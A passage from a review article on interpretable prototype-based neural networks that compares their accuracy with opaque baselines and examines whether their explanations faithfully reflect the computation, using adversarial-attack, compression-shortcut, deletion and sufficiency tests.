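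On the heartbeat data, ProSeNet and the encoder alone differ more in recall and precision than in accuracy. About 83% of the beats are normal, so a model that called every beat normal would be about 83% accurate. Averages over the five classes are more informative because they count rare kinds of beat as much as normal ones. ProSeNet's average recall, the share of each class's beats that it found, was 92.6%, compared with 89.3% for the encoder alone. Its average precision, the share of beats assigned to a class that belonged to it, was 85.0%, compared with 90.0%.

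For ProtoPNet, the cost depended on the encoder. Chen and colleagues tested six convolutional networks on photographs of 200 bird species, with three runs each:

| Encoder | ProtoPNet | Encoder alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1 ± 0.2 | 74.6 ± 0.2 | +1.5 |
| VGG-19 | 78.0 ± 0.2 | 75.1 ± 0.4 | +2.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2 ± 0.1 | 82.3 ± 0.3 | −3.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0 ± 0.3 | 81.5 ± 0.4 | −3.5 |
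| DenseNet-121 | 80.2 ± 0.2 | 80.5 ± 0.1 | −0.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1 ± 0.3 | 82.2 ± 0.2 | −2.1 |

Prototypes raised the accuracy of the two weakest encoders and lowered that of the others. The best ProtoPNet was 2.1 percentage points less accurate than the best plain network. On photographs of 196 car models, the differences were at most 3 points.

Chen and colleagues had also made these bird photographs easier to classify by cropping them to the bird, using boxes supplied with the dataset. On full photographs, ProtoPNet's accuracy was only 72.7% with VGG-19, and it fell from 80.2% to 74.4% with DenseNet-121.

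Chen and colleagues recovered much of the lost accuracy by adding the class scores of three ProtoPNets with different encoders. The combination reached 84.8% on cropped birds, close to the 85.1% of a strong opaque classifier, and 91.4% on cars, compared with 92.8% for the best competitor. Combining opaque networks usually makes them more accurate too, so a fairer comparison would be with a combination of plain encoders. The combination also increases the explanation from ten prototypes per species to thirty.

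### SelfExplain and SESM

SelfExplain was more accurate than the plain transformer in nine of ten comparisons. The table shows the version that retrieves five phrases:

| Task | XLNet alone | With SelfExplain | RoBERTa alone | With SelfExplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two classes | 93.4 | 94.6 | 94.8 | 95.1 |
| Film reviews, five classes | 53.8 | 55.2 | 53.5 | 54.3 |
| Questions, 6 types | 96.6 | 96.4 | 97.0 | 97.6 |
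| Questions, 50 types | 82.8 | 83.0 | 89.0 | 89.4 |
| Subjective or objective sentences | 96.2 | 96.4 | 96.2 | 96.3 |

Many of these differences amount to only a few test sentences. The test set for six question types has 500 questions, so the only loss, 0.2 points, is one question. The gain of 1.4 points on five-class film reviews is about 15 sentences out of 1,101. Rajagopal and colleagues do not report how much the results vary across runs, so some of the gains may be due to chance. They also tried four values for each of the two constants that weight the explanation layers and reported the best configuration, an advantage the plain transformers did not have. For two-class film reviews, they tested on the development set, which researchers normally use to choose settings, because the official test set is part of a public benchmark.

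SelfExplain's results suggest that training a transformer to produce explanations alongside its predictions does little harm to accuracy. But SelfExplain doesn't use the explanation to predict the label, so even a reliable gain would not show how much accuracy, if any, a model would lose if its label depended on the retrieved phrases.

SESM computes its label from the parts it selects. Zhang and colleagues compared it with two plain networks, an LSTM and a convolutional network (CNN), and with earlier interpretable models. The last task in the table is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

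| Task | LSTM | CNN | ProSeNet | SelfExplain | SESM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeats | 98.5 | 98.4 | 97.8 | – | 98.2 |
| Proteins | 52.6 | 53.8 | 48.9 | – | 52.6 |
| Reviews, two classes | 95.3 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 95.1 | 94.9 |
| Reviews, five classes | 70.4 | 70.4 | 69.4 | 68.9 | 69.5 |
| Sentence pairs | 78.6 | 81.0 | 74.1 | 72.8 | 80.3 |

SESM scored 0.3 to 1.2 points below the better plain network on every task. Zhang and colleagues conclude that all the interpretable models lost some accuracy, although ProSeNet equalled the CNN on two-class reviews. The figures are averages over ten runs, again without a spread, so the smallest gaps are hard to judge. SESM's lower scores on all five tasks are better evidence of a real loss of accuracy than any single gap.

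A second version of SESM, trained with more weight on rare heartbeats, reached 98.7% and beat both plain networks. However, the plain networks were trained without this extra weight.

### Weak baselines and old encoders

The ProSeNet column in this comparison needs particular caution because Zhang and colleagues had no official code and adapted a reimplementation from GitHub. Its programmer, rgmyr, warns in *TensorFlow-ProSeNet* that the code needs debugging. On heartbeat data, its final weights tended to collapse until prototypes supported only the "normal" class. Giving rare classes more weight did not help, nor did stronger penalties or training the encoder first and then freezing it.

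Zhang and colleagues' adapted version must have worked better than this, because it reached 97.8% on heartbeats, almost the same as Ming and colleagues' figure. But it often failed when they gave rare classes more weight, so they trained all the baselines without such weights. Its poor results on proteins and sentence pairs could therefore be due to the code as much as the design. On proteins, it was 3.7 points behind an LSTM, while Ming and colleagues found a gap of only 0.4 points on other protein data.

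SelfExplain's result on sentence pairs is also weak evidence about the design, because Rajagopal and colleagues built the model for single sentences. Zhang and colleagues had to adapt it to compare phrases across two sentences.

Scores from different papers are rarely comparable, even for tasks with the same name. ProSeNet classified 97.0% of proteins correctly in Ming and colleagues' experiment and 48.9% in Zhang and colleagues'. Both experiments used the 100 largest families, but from different databases.

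The training procedure can affect accuracy even more than the data does. Kim and Ha (2026), in *Engram Memory Network*, trained ProtoPNet on the same 200 bird species that Chen and colleagues used and got 22.4% accuracy. Chen and colleagues' individual networks had scored between 72.7% and 80.2%, depending on the encoder and the cropping. Kim and Ha followed each method's official instructions but used the same preprocessing for all of them, which may not have suited ProtoPNet.

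Kim and Ha's results for ProtoPFormer, a transformer-based prototype network, include another apparent failure. On photographs of skin lesions, its accuracy was 66.95% with a standard deviation of zero. Ordinary moles make up 66.95% of that dataset, so the network probably classified every lesion as an ordinary mole. Kim and Ha's own network, EMN, had the highest average accuracy over five datasets, but it led the next best, ProtoViT, by only 0.08 points and was less accurate than ProtoViT on three of the five. They did not compare EMN with its encoder alone, so their experiment doesn't measure how much accuracy EMN loses by using prototypes.

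Even when the comparison is fair, a prototype model that matches an old encoder may be less accurate than the best models available. ProSeNet nearly equalled an LSTM in 2019, the same year XLNet and RoBERTa came out. In ProtoPNet's own comparison on full bird photographs, the best classifier, MA-CNN, scored 86.5%, while three combined ProtoPNets scored 80.8%. MA-CNN shows which parts of an image it uses but gives no similar examples. Replacing it with the ProtoPNets would have lowered accuracy by 5.7 points, more than any of the gaps between a ProtoPNet and its own encoder.

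### Choosing the number of prototypes

The number of prototypes, k, which the designer chooses, also affects how much accuracy is lost. When Ming and colleagues increased k in ProSeNet, accuracy rose steeply and then flattened after about 100 prototypes for proteins and 40 for two-class reviews. By then, the protein model had reached one prototype per family. The review model needed about twenty per class, presumably because there are many ways to praise or criticise a restaurant.

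Ming and colleagues suggest starting with a small number of prototypes, such as one per class, and adding more until the improvement becomes negligible. Their own models used more prototypes than this rule would suggest, with 200 for proteins and 100 for two-class reviews. The extra prototypes added little accuracy and made the complete list harder to read.

Elhadri and colleagues note that fewer prototypes are easier to take in, but using more lets each one have a clearer meaning. They know of no method for finding the best number.

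Kim and Ha's EMN benefits similarly from a larger collection. It stores whole training images and predicts from their labels, giving more weight to the images that best match the input. When Kim and Ha increased the collection from 200 images to 5,000, accuracy stayed between 96.6% and 96.7% on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. But the three images shown to the reader became visually more similar to the input, according to two automatic measures. This would help someone check a single prediction, but reviewing the whole model would mean looking through 25 times as many images.

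### Trimming and sparsity

Trimming the prototypes makes ProSeNet easier to read and reduces accuracy less than most other ways of doing so. It shortened the average review prototype from 20.1 to 15.1 words and the average protein prototype from 274.5 to 130.7 amino acids. Ming and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy on either task.

This is unsurprising if the published formula is right, because each deletion then brings the prototype closer to the vector the network learned. A trimmed prototype should therefore change the network less than the full training sequence would.

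Penalty terms have more varied effects. ProSeNet's diversity penalty raised accuracy on proteins, while SENN's stability penalty lowered accuracy by about 0.4 points at its heaviest setting. EMN's separation penalty encourages each prediction to rely on about three stored images. Removing it raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 96.7% to 97.4%, or about a fifth fewer errors, but made the retrieved images slightly less similar to the input.

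Shortening an explanation can lower accuracy, although a designer can choose a length that is both short and accurate. When Kim and Ha set the target to one example per explanation, accuracy was 96.2%. It rose to 96.7% with a target of three and stayed there with five and seven. These differences are small, and results also vary between experiments, since Kim and Ha report both 96.4% and 96.7% for EMN on CIFAR-10.

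### Strong pretrained encoders

Most of the comparisons so far used encoders from before 2020. In *DisParQ*, Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026) tested several interpretable image models with DINOv2, an encoder that other researchers had trained on a large collection of unlabeled images. They kept DINOv2 frozen, so training did not change it. Their plain baseline is a linear probe, a single linear layer that predicts the class from the encoder's output.

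The first model is PIP-Net, whose prototypes compete for each image patch. The second is ProtoQuant, a newer prototype network designed for frozen encoders. The third is the researchers' own DisParQ, which assigns every location in an image to one of at most 16 concepts, chosen from a dictionary of 1,024. Each concept has a prototype vector, which DisParQ learns without class labels.

| Dataset | DINOv2 alone | PIP-Net | ProtoQuant | DisParQ |
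|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 90.4 | 88.9 | 84.9 | 89.4 |
| Cars | 93.2 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 91.0 |
| Dogs | 88.6 | 87.1 | 86.0 | 87.8 |
| Flowers | 99.7 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.7 |
| PartImageNet (objects with marked parts) | 89.3 | 87.5 | 87.8 | 89.2 |

PIP-Net lost between 0.1 and 1.8 points of accuracy, and DisParQ between 0 and 2.2. ProtoQuant's losses were similar except on birds, where it lost 5.5. On ImageNet, which is much larger, DisParQ scored 83.2%, compared with 83.4% for DINOv2 alone. These results support Rudin's position more than the older results do, because the loss on some datasets is now close to zero. The choice of encoder now matters more than the prototypes. PIP-Net's 88.9% on birds is almost 9 points higher than the best single ProtoPNet's score, although the images were prepared differently in the two experiments.

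The losses are small partly because of how Pardyl and colleagues measured accuracy. They trained a new linear layer on the prototype scores of PIP-Net and ProtoQuant instead of using each network's own final layer. Most weights in PIP-Net's own final layer are zero, which keeps explanations short, and a layer without that restriction may be more accurate.

DisParQ's label also depends on a step that a reader can't follow. A small transformer turns the concepts back into an approximation of DINOv2's output, which the linear layer then classifies. All the information about the image passes through the concepts, but the label isn't a simple sum of their contributions. To explain a prediction, Pardyl and colleagues remove one concept at a time and measure how much the predicted class's score falls.

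Each concept also comes with a code for its appearance, so that "wheel" can stand for a particular type of wheel. Removing these codes lowered accuracy by 12.2 points. An explanation that listed only the concepts and their locations would therefore leave out much of the information the classifier relied on.

*DINO-QPM* (Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn, 2026) reports an interpretable model that is more accurate than its baseline, a linear probe. The model comes from the research group behind Q-SENN and is not a prototype network, because it doesn't compare images with stored examples. It selects 50 features in total and assigns five of them to each class. With a frozen DINOv2, it reached 88.3% accuracy on birds and 94.0% on cars, while the linear probe reached 87.9% and 91.7%.

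DINO-QPM's advantage on birds depends on a weak baseline. Pardyl and colleagues' linear probe used the same size of DINOv2 and scored 90.4% on birds and 93.2% on cars. DINO-QPM beats it only on cars. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that their own probe scored lower than the one in the original DINOv2 paper, which used a different evaluation method.

Their other experiments are better evidence that restrictions can help. A version of their model that used all 512 features for every class reached 78.1% accuracy on birds, about 10 points lower than the version with five features per class. Reducing the model further, to 40 features in total and four per class, didn't change its accuracy on either dataset. Penalizing scattered activations also improved accuracy, perhaps because it made the features respond to the bird instead of the background.

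A larger encoder did not always make DINO-QPM more accurate. Its accuracy on birds was 83.4% with the small version of DINOv2, 88.3% with the medium one and 86.5% with the large one. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the large version's patch vectors, which DINO-QPM relies on, contain too little information about the image as a whole.

All of these recent results are for images. The text comparisons above used encoders from 2019 or earlier. In the strongest of them, which used RoBERTa, the label did not depend on the explanation.

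### Training, tuning and speed

Apart from any loss of accuracy, prototype networks can take longer to train than opaque ones, and their training is less stable, according to Elhadri and colleagues. One reason is that many of them need several stages of training. ProtoPNet alternates between gradient descent, projection and refitting the last layer. EMN starts from a pretrained encoder, trains it together with a decoder for 30 to 50 epochs, and then trains the whole network for another 50. On CIFAR-10, this took about three hours on a single graphics processor.

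ProSeNet has eight settings to tune besides the usual ones for its encoder: four penalty constants, a distance threshold, the number of prototypes, the interval between projections and the beam width for trimming. Trying three values for each in every combination would take 6,561 training runs. Designers test far fewer, so a prototype network may perform poorly because nobody found good settings for it.

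Trimming sacrifices little accuracy but can require a lot of computation. Going by the average lengths, shortening one protein prototype from 274 to 131 amino acids would require ProSeNet to encode about 87,000 candidate sequences. Trimming 200 prototypes would require around 17 million, compared with only 62,000 for one pass through the training set. Trimming a review prototype would require only about 300 candidates. Trimming long sequences every few epochs would therefore take up most of the training time. The paper doesn't make it entirely clear whether Ming and colleagues did this. In rgmyr's reading, trimming is probably only a tool for interpreting the finished network.

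Frozen encoders make training faster because the encoder needs to process each image only once and its output can be stored. Zimmermann and colleagues measured 6 seconds per epoch for DINO-QPM, compared with 3 for the linear probe and 40 for an earlier version of their model that trained its whole encoder. Freezing the encoder helps only if it already captures what the task needs. With the original DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, DINO-QPM reached just 37.1% accuracy on birds.

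Elhadri and colleagues also report that prototype networks often take longer than opaque ones to process a new input. The prototype comparisons may not be the main reason. ProtoPNet compares each of 2,000 prototypes with 49 cells, so it computes 98,000 distances. With 512 numbers per vector, this takes about 50 million multiplications, while an encoder such as ResNet-34 needs more than three billion. Other designs add slower steps. SelfExplain parses each sentence, and EMN updates its matches 24 times before predicting.

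## Do the explanations show what the network computed?

Someone who reads a prototype explanation may conclude that the network computed its label from the similarities shown, and that the matched parts show why they matched. ProtoPNet and ProSeNet guarantee that the label depends only on similarities, because their final layers receive no other information about the input. SelfExplain doesn't guarantee this, because an ordinary classifier produces its label. No architecture guarantees that a reader can tell why two parts matched.

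Elhadri and colleagues point out that a match doesn't show whether the network responded to shape, colour or texture. If a network matches one red head with another, a reader may think the beak's shape mattered when only the colour did. This mistake is easy to make with rectangular patches because they usually contain several things. In one example, a ProtoPNet sorts neighbourhoods by house price, using patches so large that a viewer can't tell which of their many elements mattered. Elhadri and colleagues warn that viewers may then see what they expect to see. LucidPPN, a later design, gives separate information about colour but not about shape or texture.

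The explanations also show less of the computation than the architecture seems to guarantee, because the network uses all its similarities to the prototypes but the reader sees only a few of them.

### Which similarities are enough to settle the label?

Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, show how a short list can mislead. In their invented example, a network with five prototypes distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins:

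| Prototype | Weight for "emperor" | Weight for "royal" | Similarity in image 1 | Similarity in image 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| emperor neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| royal crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

Image 1 scores 47 for "emperor" and 115 for "royal", so the network labels it a royal penguin. An explanation that shows only the best match would be "royal beak, similarity 8". Image 2 would get the same explanation, because its best match and similarity are the same, but the network labels it an emperor penguin, with scores of 137 for "emperor" and 115 for "royal".

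An abductive latent explanation avoids this. It is a list of facts about the encoded image, and any other image for which they all hold gets the same label. The simplest way to build one is to add prototypes, starting with the most similar, until the label is certain. Because of this order, no unlisted prototype can have a higher similarity than the last one listed. To check a list, the algorithm takes each rival class and gives every unlisted prototype the possible similarity that would most help that rival. If the predicted class still scores higher than every rival, the list is long enough.

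With only the royal beak on the list, the other four similarities could be anything from 0 to 8. In the worst case, the crest has a similarity of 0 and the other three have 8, which gives 216 for "emperor" and 120 for "royal", so the label is not yet certain. Adding the neck patch, with its similarity of 3, limits the remaining three to between 0 and 3. The worst case is now 81 for "emperor" and 95 for "royal", so these two prototypes are enough to guarantee the label.

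Real networks need much longer lists. Soria and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet on each of seven image datasets. The average list had 9 prototypes for handwritten digits, 25 for car models, 78 for pets and 239 for birds. ProtoPNet's usual explanation shows about ten. Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all such explanations are misleading for the networks they tested. That is plausible for birds, but the averages don't establish it for cars. Correctly classified car photographs needed only 12 prototypes on average, so many may have needed fewer than ten.

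Wrong predictions needed longer lists, averaging 141 prototypes for misclassified cars. The winning class probably had a smaller lead in these cases, so ruling out the other classes took more facts. Soria and colleagues suggest that the length of the list could measure the model's uncertainty.

They also tried listing distances between individual image cells and prototypes, because a cell's distance from one prototype limits its distances from the others. If a cell lies 0.1 from the royal beak prototype, and that prototype lies 2.0 from the emperor beak prototype, then by the triangle inequality the cell lies between 1.9 and 2.1 from the emperor beak. Under ProtoPNet's formula, its similarity to the emperor beak is then between 0.20 and 0.24, even though the explanation doesn't list that distance. A final pass deletes every distance that isn't needed for the guarantee.

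This works well for the small CIFAR-10 photographs, which the encoder reduces to a single cell. Explanations for correctly classified photographs needed about 7 distances, compared with 37 prototypes under the simpler method. For bird photographs, explanations needed 671 distances on average when the classification was correct and all 98,000 when it was wrong. Soria and colleagues accept that people can't read such explanations, but they regard the length as a finding about the networks and not a limitation of their method. This view is only partly convincing because the worst case may combine similarities that no real photograph would produce, so some of the length comes from the check being conservative.

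In 2026, Soria and colleagues extended the method to networks that measure similarity in other ways. The network that needed the shortest list varied by dataset. TesNet's lists were much shorter than ProtoPNet's on birds but longer on flowers (295 prototypes compared with 199). PIP-Net benefits from having few non-zero weights. Once a list includes every prototype with a weight for the predicted class, that class's score is fixed, and only the other classes' scores remain uncertain. Lists built this way averaged 30 prototypes on pets, compared with 99 for ProtoPNet. Computing time is another obstacle. For a ProtoPNet on birds, computing a list of prototypes took about a second, but the tighter of the two methods that use distances took an average of 41 minutes.

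These guarantees cover only the computation after the image is encoded. They show which similarities are enough to determine the predicted label, but not what in the photograph made a similarity high.

### A bird's head on its stomach

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested whether a high similarity score means that two image patches look alike. They took a photograph that a ProtoPNet classified correctly and one of the prototypes that best matched it, such as a bird's head. They then searched for small pixel changes that would lower the prototype's similarity to the head in the photograph and raise it elsewhere, such as on the stomach.

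The search used projected gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that helps most and trims any change that exceeds a limit. It ran for 40 steps with a limit of 8/255, about 3% of a pixel's full range, which is too small for people to notice. In the published examples, the network matched the head prototype to the stomach with high similarity and still named the right species.

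The label can stay the same because ProtoPNet ignores where in the image a prototype's best match occurs. The strange highlight therefore accurately shows what the network computed. But a high similarity to a head does not mean the network has found something that looks like a head.

To measure how often this works, Hoffmann and colleagues took 200 correctly classified photographs and tried to move each of the five best matches. They counted moving at least one as a success. They then repeated the test on networks that had undergone adversarial training, which uses photographs that already contain disruptive changes of this size.

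| Encoder | Training | Accuracy on unaltered photographs | Photographs with a moved match |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ordinary | 75.8% | 99.5% |
| ResNet-18 | adversarial | 56.3% | 34.0% |
| ResNet-34 | ordinary | 79.6% | 93.0% |
| ResNet-34 | adversarial | 58.8% | 27.0% |

Adversarial training made the matches much harder to move, but it lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points, several times the drop Chen and colleagues saw when they added prototypes. The attack success rates are somewhat generous, because an attack counted as successful if it moved at least one of five matches, whether or not the label stayed correct.

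The weakness also affects predicted labels. When the changes targeted the label instead of the explanation, the ordinary networks misclassified every test photograph. The prototypes are vulnerable because the encoder is, and a user who faces no attacker may never encounter the problem.

### A clue that the patches did not show

In their other experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues chose 100 of the 200 bird species at random and applied JPEG compression at 20% quality to all the training photographs of those species. JPEG compression makes image files smaller by discarding fine detail, and leaves faint marks that people barely notice. Something similar could happen by accident, without an attacker, if a dataset combined photographs from different sources.

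The trained networks gave sensible explanations for compressed test photographs, with high similarities between parts that looked alike. When the researchers supplied the original, uncompressed photographs, the similarities fell sharply. They fell by different proportions, so the highest-scoring prototypes were often different from those for the compressed versions, which changed the explanations.

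The drop in accuracy when the compression marks were removed shows how much the networks relied on them. ResNet-18's accuracy was 80.2% when the test photographs had the same compression as the training photographs and 44.8% when no test photographs were compressed. Only half of the species had photographs that differed between the two tests. If both halves had about the same number of photographs, accuracy on the affected species must have fallen by about 71 points. The same calculation gives 72 points for ResNet-34 and 63 for VGG-19.

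The networks had evidently learned to use compression marks to narrow down the species. A reader shown a patch of wing beside a similar one would have concluded that the network had recognised the wing. The patch was in a sensible place, but the explanation did not show that compression mattered.

This problem could be fixed with less loss of accuracy. Hoffmann and colleagues retrained the networks with a 50% chance of compressing any photograph, whatever its species, so the compression marks were no longer related to the label. Across the three encoders, accuracy on uncompressed photographs was then 76.3% to 77.7%, between 1.9 points lower and 0.6 points higher than with ordinary ProtoPNets. Compression still affected the similarities somewhat, but much less than before.

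The remedy works only if someone suspects which clue the network is using. Hoffmann and colleagues note that flaws are easy to spot in photographs of birds but harder to spot in medical images, where people may hope to learn about a disease from what the network picks out. *Deep Prototype Learning* lists misleading clues that prototypes can pick up from medical images, including text markers on X-rays, image edges and coloured artefacts on skin.

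### The same output from different concepts

Networks that follow the SENN template have a similar weakness. *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models* (Zheng, 2019) reported inputs that significantly changed such models' explanations without changing their outputs. The paper attributes this to the stage that turns the input into concepts. The coefficients that map concepts to labels were stable, but nothing made the concepts themselves robust.

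The invented review classifier from the first section shows how this can happen. It activates praise for the food at 0.8 and complaints about the service at 0.9, with relevances of +1 and −2, so the output is −1.0. Suppose a small change to the input lowers the activations to 0.2 and 0.6 but doesn't change the relevances. The output is still 0.2 − 1.2 = −1.0, but the explanation now shows praise contributing 0.2 instead of 0.8. SENN's stability penalty would not prevent this, because it constrains changes in the relevances but not in the concept activations.

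### The pixels behind a highlighted patch

A highlight can also be in the wrong place without any tampering. Each of ProtoPNet's cells depends on a larger area of the image than the patch drawn for it, and the size of that area can be calculated.

VGG-16, one of the encoders that Chen and colleagues used, has 13 layers of 3-by-3 filters and halves the resolution five times. Each filter layer before the first halving widens the area of the photograph that a cell depends on by two pixels, and each halving doubles the amount that later layers add. A cell in the final 7 by 7 grid can therefore depend on an area up to 212 pixels wide, although its own share of the 224-pixel-wide photograph is only 32 pixels wide. Pixels far from the centre of this area usually have less influence on the cell, but they can still affect it.

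Both pictures in an explanation have this problem, because the cell from the new photograph and the cell that supplied the prototype may each contain information from outside the patch shown.

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, call this problem spatial explanation misalignment. They introduce metrics to measure it and a method to compensate for it. They apply the method to existing prototype networks and report that it is effective. *Deep Prototype Learning* recommends changing the encoder so that its features are strictly local. SCNpro's filters already have this property for text.

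Better localisation would not have exposed the JPEG problem, however, because compression leaves marks throughout a photograph, including inside the patch that the network highlights. Even a perfectly placed rectangle would show only which pixels the network used, not which property of those pixels.

### Is the explanation enough to recover the label?

For text, researchers have more often tested whether an explanation is sufficient, meaning that the prediction can be recovered from the explanation alone. Rajagopal and colleagues tested SelfExplain with FRESH, a procedure that trains a new classifier, based on the pretrained transformer BERT, on only the explanations. The task was to label film reviews as positive or negative, and each explanation could be at most 20% as long as the review.

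| What the new classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| SelfExplain's phrases from the training set | 93% |
| The full review | 90% |
| SelfExplain's phrases from the review | 84% |
| Words with the highest attention weights | 81% |
| Lei and colleagues' rationales | 71–74% |
| Words with the largest gradients | 68–70% |
| Bastings and colleagues' rationales | 59–60% |

Oddly, two phrases from other reviews are more informative about a review than its full text. Rajagopal and colleagues suggest that the retrieved phrases are relevant enough to help disambiguate the review.

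A less flattering explanation is that the phrases reveal the label SelfExplain had already chosen. Suppose the model retrieved "bravo" for every review it classified as positive and "tumble weed" for every review it classified as negative. The new classifier would learn this code and match SelfExplain's accuracy of about 95% on film reviews, even though the phrases contained no other information about the review. It would beat the 90% it achieved with the full text only because SelfExplain was the better classifier.

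SelfExplain's design makes such a code likely, because its training loss rewards the retrieved phrases for predicting the label, whatever they mean to a reader. For example, SelfExplain retrieved "held my interest" for "very bad", so the new classifier could learn that "held my interest" indicates a negative review.

The 93% therefore shows that the phrases are sufficient in the narrow sense that a classifier trained on them can recover the label, but not that they express the reasons for it. A classifier trained on ordinary reviews would be a stricter test because it would not have learned the code. Given only "held my interest", it would presumably predict a positive review.

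The 84% for phrases from the review itself is more useful evidence, because the review is the text that the model had to classify, and at most a fifth of it was enough to recover most of the accuracy.

Rajagopal and colleagues also deleted the top-ranked phrases from 50 reviews. SelfExplain's accuracy fell by about 14%, and people's accuracy on the shortened reviews fell by 7%. This supports the ranking, since deleting phrases changes the text that the main classifier receives. But they don't report the effect of deleting other phrases of the same length. Deleting almost any words from a short review might lower accuracy, so the size of the effect is hard to interpret.

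### What happens when parts are removed?

Zhang and colleagues used a deletion test to compare SESM with other models. Their measure is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. It ranks the units of an explanation by importance, removes them one after another, and averages the resulting falls in the probability of the predicted class:

AOPC = average over inputs of (1/(H − 1)) Σₕ [f(x) − f(x without its top h units)]

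Here H is the number of units, f is the probability of the class the model originally predicted, and h runs from 1 to H − 1, so the last unit always remains.

The three-headed SESM from the earlier example gave the review "tasty pizza but the service was slow" an 80% probability of being negative. Its parts, in order of weight, were "service slow", "tasty but slow" and "tasty pizza":

| Parts removed | Score for "negative" | Score for "positive" | Probability of "negative" | Fall |
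|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.1 | 0.7 | 0.80 | – |
| service slow | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| service slow; tasty but slow | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The average fall, about 0.36, is the AOPC for this review. A high AOPC means that the top-ranked units had a large effect on the prediction.

SESM had the highest AOPC on all five tasks. Zhang and colleagues' baselines also included SAN, a classifier that weights the elements of a sequence by attention.

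| Task | SAN | ProSeNet | SelfExplain | SESM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeats | 0.176 | 0.186 | – | 0.232 |
| Proteins | 0.130 | 0.092 | – | 0.135 |
| Reviews, two classes | 0.363 | 0.375 | 0.379 | 0.480 |
| Reviews, five classes | 0.257 | 0.222 | 0.268 | 0.336 |
| Sentence pairs | 0.267 | 0.208 | 0.287 | 0.412 |

These numbers are probably not comparable. For SESM, Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the input, so the evidence itself disappeared. For ProSeNet, they removed prototypes, while the encoding of the whole review stayed the same. If ProSeNet has several similar prototypes, the remaining ones can still support the same label.

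Removing the phrases that SelfExplain retrieves can't change its main classifier's label probabilities. To get an AOPC of 0.379 for SelfExplain, Zhang and colleagues must therefore have either deleted phrases from the input or used the output of one of the explanation layers. Their paper describes the procedure only as deleting the most relevant prototypes, or prototypical parts for SESM.

AOPC is also higher for models that concentrate their evidence, even when their explanations are no more faithful. Suppose two models each have three units and give "negative" a lead of 2 points, or a probability of 88%. In the first model, one unit contributes the whole lead, while in the second, each unit contributes a third of it. Both explanations are exact, since the listed contributions add up to the score, but the AOPC is 0.38 for the first model and 0.15 for the second.

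Zhang and colleagues intended part of this effect, because they wanted the measure to penalise redundant prototypes. SESM's higher scores are good evidence that a few of its parts account for much of each prediction, but weak evidence that its explanations are more faithful than those of ProSeNet, whose similarities and weights fully determine its class scores. Comparing each model's AOPC with the AOPC from removing its units in random order would at least show whether the model's own ranking was informative.

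### A label hidden in the choice of words

Deletion and sufficiency tests are both problematic for models that select their own evidence. Zhang and colleagues write that SESM encodes only the selected elements to completely eliminate the effect of the others. But each head selects elements based on the whole sequence, so the selection itself can carry information about the discarded elements.

Suppose a selector can use the full text of a film review to classify it as positive or negative. It could then select the word "the" from every negative review and "a" from every positive one. The network that predicts the label would only have to learn which word goes with which label. Its predictions would be as accurate as the selector's and would depend only on the selected word, but a reader who saw "the" highlighted would not learn why the review is negative.

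Such a model would do well on both tests. A new classifier trained on the selected words would learn the same code, so the explanation would appear sufficient. Removing "the" would take away the only signal the predictor uses, so the AOPC could also be high.

SESM's stability penalty makes this code harder to learn, because it encourages each head to select parts with similar encodings in every input. But information can also reach the output through the weights, which a separate network computes from the whole sequence. One head could always select a part that counts as "negative" and another a part that counts as "positive". The network that sets the weights could then classify the review by itself and give more weight to the head that matches its decision, so the selected parts would only signal a decision made elsewhere.

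None of this shows that SESM behaves this way. The selections of Lei and colleagues' related model mostly agreed with people's markings, so they were far from arbitrary. A more direct check would keep the selected words fixed and change only the rest of the review. If the label often changed, the selected words could not be the full explanation. Giving the selected words to a classifier trained on complete reviews would also help, because that classifier could not have learned a private code.

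### How often do researchers test faithfulness?

Most papers on medical prototype networks include no such test. *Deep Prototype Learning*, the November 2026 survey, covers 486 studies of prototypes in medical imaging and analyses 101 of them in detail. Only 26 of those give explicit explanations by example, 20 with parts of images and six with whole cases. The others mostly use prototypes for other purposes, such as learning from few labelled images.

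Only four of the 26 papers test whether their explanations are faithful. These four cover brain scans, chest X-rays, retinal scans, skin lesions and bone X-rays. The counts don't measure routine practice, because the survey required its classification and segmentation papers to propose new methods and to include experiments that removed or altered the prototypes. If anything, such papers are probably more thorough than average.

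For networks that can also reach the label by a route that bypasses the prototypes, the survey proposes checking whether the prediction changes when the prototype branch is turned off. If it doesn't, the prototypes don't drive the prediction. SelfExplain, though not a medical model, would fail this check. For networks that pass it or have no such route, the survey recommends faithfulness tests such as removing the matched region from the image.

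The remaining 22 papers offer weaker evidence, such as a few hand-picked images or a comparison of heat maps with lesions that experts marked. Overlap with a lesion is reassuring, but it shows only that the heat map highlights the right location. A network can highlight the right location and still respond to something irrelevant there, as the ProtoPNets trained on compressed bird photographs did.

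## Do the explanations help people, and can people correct the prototypes?

An explanation can describe a network's computation accurately and still not help the person reading it. Some researchers ask people which explanations they like or trust. Others ask whether people agree that an input resembles the prototype the network matched it with, or test whether an explanation helps people predict the network's label or notice its mistakes. A good result on one of these tests is weak evidence of a good result on the others. Someone might like being told that the pizza review resembles "good food but worst service", agree that the two are alike, and still fail to notice the next time the network gets a review wrong.

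### Do people like the explanations?

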